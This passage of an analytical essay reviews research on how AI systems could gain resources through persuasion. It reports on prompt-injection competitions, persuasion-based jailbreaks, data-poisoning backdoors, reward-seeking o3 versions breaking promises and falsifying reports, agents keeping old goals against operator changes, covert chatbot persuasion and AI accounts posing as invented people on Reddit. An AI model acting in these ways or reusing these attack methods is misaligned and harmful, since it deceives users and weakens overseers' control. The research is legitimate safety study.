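Changing someone's opinion also falls short of gaining control of resources. Trustees decide as a group, under rules, with advisers and a legal duty to the teachers. The experiments tested individuals who answered to nobody, and the sums at stake ranged from about a dollar to a chance at £97. A trustee might defend the teachers' savings much harder than a survey participant defends a spare pound. But a firm that wanted those savings could spend months trying to persuade a handful of people, and would not need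 to sway the average member of the public.

The rapid fading helps the trustees only if they decide slowly. If we crudely assume that each point of opinion moves 1% of an owner's resources, a firm that had to wait ten months for its money would receive 1.9% of them, while one that got a binding signature at the end of the conversation would receive 12.9% and keep it after the effect faded.

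## Experiments on how far AI systems themselves can be swayed

The investment firm could also try to sway the fund's AI instead of its trustees, and the fund could try the same with the firm's AI. In theory, an ideal maximizer would resist any attempt to change its goal. Today's most capable AI systems are language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from training that rewards good answers. An operator usually gives such a model its goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it starts work. Researchers can measure how firmly the model keeps to that goal.

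### Drifting from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to change. The researchers measured the share of its budget each agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, and compared this with a run without the pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% had a drift score of 0.2.

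When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. The profit goal, which is closer to a growth maximizer's, was therefore easier to dislodge. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models leaned towards environmental goals or the environmental messages were just more effective. Messages worked best when they appealed to qualities that developers train into models, such as helpfulness. For example, an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds drew agents away from cutting emissions more effectively than a blunt demand did. A more emphatic prompt, which called the assigned goal the only one and told the agent to ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

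Emphasis helped less in another test, where agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to cutting them. The longer they had pursued profit, the more of that behavior carried over after the switch, mostly because they failed to sell their old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. The strategy-stealing assumption depends on a similar switch, from gathering resources to using them. An AI that kept gathering resources when it should have stopped would behave like a growth maximizer, even if no rival had tried to persuade it.

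In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them kept maximizing profits for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini drifted under the same prompt, so the newer models seem steadier. But that prompt was even more explicit than the emphatic one from 2025, so the results can't be compared directly with the earlier scores.

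Most of the newer models also kept to a goal that many people would find repugnant. In a simulated emergency room, their instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients died, and the models received messages urging them to go by medical need instead. Only the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably from the original goal. If the investment firm told a similar model to pursue growth, appeals on behalf of retired teachers might have just as little effect.

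The newer models kept to their assigned goal much less consistently when they took over work that GPT-4o mini had begun. Given the record of 30 quarters in which the older model had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal, and in the hardest version, with a long switch between goals, only GPT-5.1 did. A rival might therefore be able to divert a strong system by first corrupting a weaker one whose work the strong system takes over. The effect was much smaller in the emergency room task, which was simpler.

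Menon and colleagues also tested direct instructions. When a user's message asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt's profit goal in every run, but the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did what the user asked. When the researchers instead replaced the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, that version of Claude kept pursuing the old one. Yielding to a user but not to the operator is close to the opposite of what an owner would want. A maximizer protecting its goal would have resisted the user too.

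### Giving way to social persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Call Me A Jerk* that a language model responds to persuasion methods salespeople have long used, such as flattery, borrowed authority and appeals to what everyone else is doing. GPT-4o mini complied with about a third of requests it should have refused, such as insulting the user, and with 72% when the researchers used these methods.

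In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, the team (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) then ran a stricter test on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances, and matched each persuasive message with one of similar length and tone that left out the persuasion. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each of the seven principles of influence tested raised compliance in every model, though two of the 21 increases could have been chance. Appeals to an earlier commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, while friendliness and praise raised it only from 19% to 26%. The models sometimes identified the attempt at persuasion in their written reasoning, but they could still be swayed.

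The study probably overstates how easily persuasion can overcome a firm refusal, because Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The persuasion also affected only the conversation in which it took place. Someone who opens a new conversation meets the same model as before, whereas a trustee who changes their mind brings the new opinion to the next meeting.

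The researchers' best explanation is that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and favour members of their own group, and from human raters who reward cooperative answers. If so, the weakness comes from how developers build language models, and a growth maximizer built differently might not have it.

### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Agents that handle email, web pages and files are exposed to anyone who can write text they will read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't have to give the agent any reason to agree.

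*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt generally counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded, from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

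Real attackers would usually find this harder, because the participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. Throughout the competition, successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, but they were very uneven across tasks. Nobody got Claude Opus 4.5 to fail in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, despite about 12,000 attempts in total.

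Other tests report far higher rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of coding agents in which 50% to 80% of attacks worked. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers count. When the competition's organizers reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, the attacks worked 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. A determined rival would choose proven attacks like these rather than a random sample of everyone's attempts.

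An injection can make an agent transfer money or approve a harmful change, whereas changing an opinion does not in itself move resources. But an injection is more like theft than conversion, because it can leave the agent's goals unchanged. The firm's AI might follow a hidden instruction to pay the fund and then go straight back to pursuing growth.

### Altered training data

An attacker who tampers with a model during training can have a more lasting effect. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, some of which outsiders can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many altered documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger.

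They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). With 250 altered documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The number of altered documents mattered much more than their share, so the extra clean text in a larger training set did little to weaken the attack.

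Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that would be more useful to a rival than one that produces gibberish. They further trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on data that included altered examples, so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of altered examples. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

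All these models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and it is uncertain whether the same number of documents would be enough for those. A backdoor also changes a model's behaviour only when its trigger appears. The fund might use one to get a single helpful action from the firm's AI at a time the fund chose, but this wouldn't give the AI any lasting concern for teachers.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

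Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intended or to aim at the score. The two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and proceeded as follows:

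1. They made two copies of the same saved version.
2. They trained each copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. Keeping the promise meant leaving the task unfinished.

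A model that cares what its developers want should follow the leaders' preference in both cases, while one that aims for a high score should follow the grader's. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
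| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did in the 87% case, so the large change came from teaching it that honesty would score well. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, had a similar pattern. The team also measured harmless choices of programming style in four saved versions. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

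These results show that someone can transform a system's behavior without giving it a new goal. If the late version was aiming for a high score, it had that aim in both columns, and only its information about how to achieve it had changed. The researchers had misled it without winning it over, but a supervisor relying on its promise would have struggled to tell the difference. A growth maximizer could be misled in the same way. If it came to believe that cheating its partners was bad for growth, it would treat them more honestly, at least until it learned otherwise.

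An outsider would struggle to use this method, because it requires retraining the model. Højmark and colleagues trained the false claims into the model rather than putting them in a prompt because they expected it to disbelieve prompted claims or recognize a test. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

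Outsiders might instead offer a reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an openly speculative essay, points out that a system that only wants high scores needs very little to be satisfied. A rival could promise it high scores after taking power, and the promise would be believable if the rival looked likely to win. Developers can use the same weakness to keep the system cooperative. A growth maximizer would be harder to win over because no small reward would satisfy it.

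### Copies and saved versions

A firm that wants to convert the boards of a hundred pension funds has to persuade each board, because people differ. If all the funds use the same AI model, one hostile text might work on many of them at once, though the competition suggests it wouldn't work every time. When the organizers repeated successful attacks on the same model, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. At a success rate of exactly half, a text read by all hundred systems would divert about fifty of them.

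Some attacks that work on one model also work on others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues took this as a sign of a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. Using models from several suppliers would therefore give the funds only partial protection.

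An attacker can also practise on its own copy of a model, trying thousands of messages without alerting the one it means to attack, whereas a trustee who notices a trick will be more careful the next time. This practice can be automated. In a test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan used an attacking AI that had trained against Claude models, and the report warns that this makes comparisons between models less reliable.

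On the other hand, an operator can restore a model from a saved version. Højmark's team could give two copies opposite beliefs and still have the original, while nobody can return a trustee to the opinions they held last March. This is a real advantage for AI systems, and a maximizer that kept secure copies of itself could use it to undo an attack on its goal. It has several limits:

- **Someone has to notice.** The attacks in the competition were designed to leave the user with a normal-looking reply.
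- **The saved version has to be clean.** If altered documents were in the original training data, every later version may contain the backdoor.
- **The work record may carry the problem.** Menon's experiments suggest that a sound model can pick up drift from the notes of the one it replaces.
- **The weakness comes back too.** A restored model is as vulnerable to the same text as it was before, unless its developers also repair it.

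Restoring the model does not recover any money it has already sent away, either.

### From language models to an ideal maximizer

None of these experiments tested a pure maximizer. A language model's behavior depends on its training, its instructions and what it has recently read, and the goals in the drift studies were only sentences in a prompt. Arike and colleagues noted that they had not studied goals that a model acquires in training, which may be harder to shift. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether outsiders could change the goal of an ideal maximizer. They are better evidence about the systems that will exist before one does, including any language model that someone releases with instructions to make a firm as large as possible. Such a rival would lack the immunity to goal changes that a maximizer has in theory.

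That doesn't remove the human side's disadvantage, because the pension fund's AI is also a language model. If hostile text can divert both systems equally well, each side can use it against the other, but an ownerless firm has no trustees for the fund to persuade. The fund would come out ahead only if its own system were better protected or its trustees caught mistakes that an unsupervised rival would miss.

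AI systems may also become harder to sway. Newer models drifted less than GPT-4o mini, and persuasion had a smaller effect on models that reason, although the requests differed between those two studies. In the competition, more capable models were not reliably safer across companies, so progress seems to depend on how developers train them. Menon and colleagues warned that agents that hold to their goals more firmly may also be harder to correct. If someone released a copy of the fund's AI with a goal of growth, the training that stops outsiders from diverting it could also stop people from changing that goal.

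## Field evidence on persuasion outside the laboratory

Anyone who knows an AI agent's email address can send it hostile text, which it will see because reading email is part of its job, but a person can avoid persuasion by deleting the message, hanging up or changing the subject. Most persuasion experiments remove that defence by paying people to stay and talk, so they can't measure reach, the share of a population that has a persuasive exchange.

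### An eight-week trial of covert persuasion

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested reach and persuasiveness together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, released in November 2026. They built a chatbot service with usual features such as web search and voice, and invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. About one in 1,100 enrolled. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service through tasks such as planning trips.

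In August 2026 the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction. When a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot had to argue, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation, against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone without conditions). Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

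The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to jobs, money and AI, which people often discuss. Everyone received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, whatever the subject.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
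| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny compared with how widely people's opinions differ. The true covert effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.07, and the single percentage point could easily be due to chance.

Even with persuasion this mild, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues concluded that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the campaign easier to notice.

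### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to discuss basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

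Limited reach explains only part of the result. Some mentions were too hedged to count as an argument, and the chatbot argued its assigned side to only about half of those who answered the final survey. Dividing the average effect by that share gives about 0.07 standard deviations for the people it reached. Reach therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in a tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

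One likely cause is that a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges during the trial, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

Timing also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on people the chatbot reached was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because the participants determined when an opening occurred.

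The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. They therefore can't say how much of the 21-point shift lasted, but they had measured how quickly an effect faded in an earlier test on the same service. In that test, they paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot. One version presented social media as good for mental health, and another gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, an effect that fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same pace, it would be about 0.06 after nine weeks, not far above the effect of covert persuasion.

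The trial also bears on asymmetric persuasion. Arguments for basic income fitted into ordinary conversation more easily than arguments against it. The chatbot raised the subject at least once with 65% of the people it was supposed to win over to the policy, and with 56% of those it was supposed to turn against it. An idea could therefore spread faster than its rivals because it suits more conversations, even if the case for it is no stronger. For example, the idea of making the fund bigger would suit almost any conversation about investing. The estimated covert effect was also larger on opponents of basic income than on supporters, whereas in open conversations supporters moved further.

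### The arithmetic of reach

If a conversation affects only the people who have it, the average shift in a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on them. An effect of 21 points on 2% of a population moves the average by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. To move the average by one point, the same conversation would have to reach almost 5% of the population.

Figures from politics suggest that 2% may be optimistic. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, cites an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The table applies the 21-point effect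 to each group.

| People reached | Reach | Shift in the population's average |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 0.42 points |
| Voters who replied to the campaign's chatbot | 1.7% | 0.36 points |
| People willing to discuss politics with an AI | 0.9% | 0.19 points |
| Voters who stayed engaged for an hour or more | 0.17% to 0.34% | 0.04 to 0.07 points |

These shifts are probably overestimates, because many replies to a text message are not conversations and voters have firmer views about candidates than about basic income. Smaller shifts could still matter in a very close election.

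The same arithmetic makes a takeover by mass persuasion look slow. Suppose a growth maximizer persuades at this rate every year, reaching 2% of the people who still oppose it. Suppose also, very generously, that each percentage point shift in opinion permanently brings it 1% of their resources. The human side then loses 0.42% of its remaining resources a year, and the maximizer needs about 160 years to go from a 1% share to half. At the 5% annual loss in the earlier example, it needed less than 14 years.

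### Elections, sales and the missing evidence

Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. If AI persuaded as well in ordinary life, he argues, the 2026 midterm elections should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

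The election result is weak evidence, however. It involved an advertisement made with AI rather than a conversation, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without it. A four-point polling error would also hide an effect of less than half a point. The low reply rate to the campaign's chatbot supports Tadepalli's case better, because it measures whether people reply at all, a step that experiments skip. He also points to the poor record of state influence campaigns.

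The Oxford researcher Felix Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), likewise considers it easier for AI to persuade people than to get their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving of 25% to 52% is far smaller than one might expect given that AI can generate arguments for almost nothing, because campaigns still have to pay to reach voters.

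In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, observes that businesses that depend on persuading people seem to have adopted AI about as fast as other office work has, and much more slowly than software companies have. If AI could already do most of a good salesperson's job, firms with sales targets would have a strong reason to use it.

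Linch's earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), estimates that AI's real-world persuasive ability is between an average person's and an average professional's. That is well below the laboratory results, in which AI beat champion debaters, but Linch trusts the overall impression of real-world effects more than the experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran some of the largest experiments, also says it is unclear how far people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations.

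Much of this reasoning relies on the absence of visible effects, but a successful covert campaign might not be visible, and businesses may be slow to change. The eight-week trial is better evidence because it compared random groups, but it tested only one topic and one deliberately restrained instruction.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

A field experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich had a very different result. They used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment. The topics ranged from whether pit bulls are especially aggressive to whether living with one's parents could ease the housing crisis, according to All Things Considered (2025), an American radio programme. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that makes them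 reconsider or modify their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the results, covers comments on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. In the generic version, the AI saw only the post. In the personalized version, it also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from their posting history. The third version used a copy of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, another AI chose the best one, and a semi-automated account published it, usually after about 15 minutes.

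| Author of the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| GPT-4o trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The personalized version outperformed 99% of regular human commenters and 98% of those who had already earned many deltas. The forum's users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

These people had asked for someone to change their minds, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reach, which limited the eight-week trial, but it does show that AI can persuade people who have not signed up for a study. A delta is a modest achievement, because a poster can award one for a single good point without changing their overall opinion. The researchers excluded more than half of the posts because the posters or others later deleted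 them, which could have affected the rates. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also takes more effort than most people put into a Reddit comment.

When the researchers told the forum what they had done, its users were angry. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts had posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. In some comments, the accounts had posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

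### Whether experiments understate AI's abilities

Linch uses the Reddit results to argue that experiments may not show everything AI can do. OpenAI had asked paid raters to judge GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the same forum, and the model scored around the 78th percentile of human writers. The Zurich accounts reached about the 98th percentile on the forum itself.

The difference is smaller than it looks. The two tests measured different things, and the most successful Zurich comments came from a combination of GPT-4o and two other models. The version using only GPT-4o reached the 88th percentile. Its extra training may have helped or hurt it, so the comparison can't show how much raters underestimate real persuasion.

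Linch considers the Zurich experiment unethical and thinks this makes it a more realistic test of illegitimate persuasion. This is harder to dismiss than Linch's other point, because ethics rules keep most researchers from letting an AI pose as a rape victim, and an unscrupulous rival would ignore those rules. But the Zurich researchers did not measure how much the false identities contributed, so honest comments may have done about as well.

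The eight-week trial was restrained too. In conversations where a classifier judged that a user's message could have led to basic income, the chatbot raised it only 11% of the time. A more aggressive instruction could have reached more people, but they might have liked the chatbot less. When the team used the open conversation's instruction to generate replies to the same messages, a program that predicts users' preferences scored those replies lower. The hidden instruction was also the only change the team made. AISI expects further training to increase persuasiveness more than larger models will, and a company that controls a chatbot could train it to persuade.

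### Stronger models and longer relationships

Most of the trial's participants used DeepSeek V3.2, a fast and inexpensive model. Only 28% ever switched to the more advanced option, Claude Sonnet 5. Before the trial, the team had compared the two in open conversations about basic income, in which DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. A better model can evidently change opinion more in a conversation, but only if the subject comes up.

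In December 2026 Linch judged it reasonably likely that AI would soon persuade better than the best humans. The prediction covers winning arguments, building relationships over time, changing what people believe others will do, and starting movements. A text conversation in a survey doesn't measure the last three. A trustee might follow a mediocre argument from an adviser who had helped them for ten years, or join a plan because all the other funds seemed to be joining.

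The trial offers little sign that the effects of repeated exposure add up. Weekly surveys found no growing effect, and people who trusted the service beforehand were not detectably easier to influence. But by the end participants had used the service for only about three months, a short time compared with a trustee's term of office, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

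### Topics people raise themselves

An AI can easily reach people who ask it for advice. Elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Everyday questions about money and work were much more common on the trial's service, at 4.5% of conversations. A trustee who uses AI at work might ask it about investments several times a day.

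Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 for *What Would Jeeves Do?* and gave a random selection up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most of those who used the assistant asked about their own household budgets, and it generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how strongly people's expectations of inflation affected their plans and their actual spending. Their understanding of economics and their uncertainty about inflation stayed largely the same.

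People who changed what they did without learning much more about the subject would find it hard to notice bad advice. The experiment shows only that AI advice can affect household spending, because the participants were prompted to start the conversations and the assistant had no hidden aim. But a supplier that secretly favoured the investment firm could wait for the trustees to ask about investment and then recommend the firm.

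The firm could not do this unless it controlled or corrupted the trustees' AI, because an AI that faithfully serves the trustees would not secretly argue for someone else's interests. Otherwise, the firm would have to approach the trustees from outside, where they could ignore it like any other salesperson.

### A few chosen targets

Average opinion matters in an election, but a rival seeking resources can target the people who own the most. Suppose the 2% of people whom a rival reaches own 40% of all resources. If a 21-point effect again brought it 21% of what they own, the rival would gain 8.4% of the total, instead of the 0.42% it would gain if they owned only an average share. Davidson expects AI to concentrate wealth in few hands, which would make such targeting more rewarding.

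A rival firm can also afford to spend far more on each target. The cost per persuaded voter is irrelevant when a single trustee's vote could decide where the savings of 200,000 teachers go. The firm could research a trustee for months, hire someone the trustee already trusts, and use AI to prepare every conversation.

Suppose the fund has nine trustees and five votes are enough to move the money. Assume, crudely, that one conversation gives each opposed trustee a 21% chance of changing sides, independently of the others. If all nine start opposed, the firm wins a majority about 2% of the time. If four already support the deal, the firm needs only one of the remaining five and succeeds about 69% of the time.

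Real trustees would probably be harder to persuade than survey participants answering a question about basic income, and they would discuss the proposal with one another, which could expose a weak argument or spread it. But the firm can look for boards that are already divided. On the same assumption, a firm that approached a hundred similar funds would expect to win over about two, even if every board started out unanimously opposed.

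## Records of everyday use: dependence, attachment and delegated judgment

A firm that wants a trustee's vote normally has to get the trustee's attention and then persuade them. It could skip both steps if it controlled an AI adviser whose recommendations the trustee always followed. Some people do let chatbots make decisions for them, and others become so fond of one that they campaign to protect it. Experiments that measure opinions before and after a debate don't capture either kind of influence. The best evidence comes from records of ordinary use and from studies that follow people for a month or longer.

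### Delegated judgment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain then worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team asked whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when that isn't what they value, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

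A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

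| What the researchers looked for | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
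| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | The user submits to the AI as a master or god | 1 in 3,900 |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. They looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the severe cases came from a few people who returned every day or from many people who had one such conversation each.

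The false beliefs usually started with the user. Claude emphatically agreed with a suspicion, for example that colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the user then built a larger theory on that agreement. Other users asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted Claude's judgment, or asked for messages to relatives and sent them unchanged. Anthropic stresses that these people were "not being passively manipulated", because they asked for the guidance and Claude gave it. Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation wouldn't cover such cases either, since nobody set out to weaken the user's reasoning.

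About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs of actions that went against the user's values. Some people immediately regretted a message they had sent and told Claude "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation in the December sample where the AI had clearly distorted someone's value judgments, which is the change a rival would most want to cause. But they could detect such a change only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might not see anything to regret.

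The pension fund's trustees have some reason for comfort. Anthropic found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 1.2% of conversations about business and finance, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Deferring to an adviser can also be sensible, just as it is reasonable for patients to defer to doctors. A trustee who knows little about bonds may serve the teachers better by following good advice.

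Even sensible deference to AI could cause problems under competition. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against fully autonomous AI. If teams that defer to AI outperform more independent ones, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people value, even if no rival persuades anyone.

### User approval as a training signal

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions. That share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false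 belief, probably because they still thought it was true.

This matters because developers use human approval to train AI. They collect people's judgments of replies, train a preference model to predict which reply people will prefer, and reward the AI for replies the model rates highly. If people like replies that encourage them to defer to the AI, training can strengthen that behaviour without anyone intending it. An AI could then weaken its owner's judgment while doing what its owner seemed to want.

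The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the model scored highest. When they picked the top-scoring reply from a larger set, the rate of disempowering answers changed little. The model's scores therefore neither reflected users' apparent preference for such answers nor counteracted it. The AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

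The rated conversations also showed a rise in moderate and severe potential for distortion, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues declined to attribute the rise to the new models. It happened gradually, over months. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models also make fewer ordinary mistakes, so there are fewer complaints about bad code and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. A change in topics can't explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within the high-risk topics.

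### A month with a chatbot, and a year

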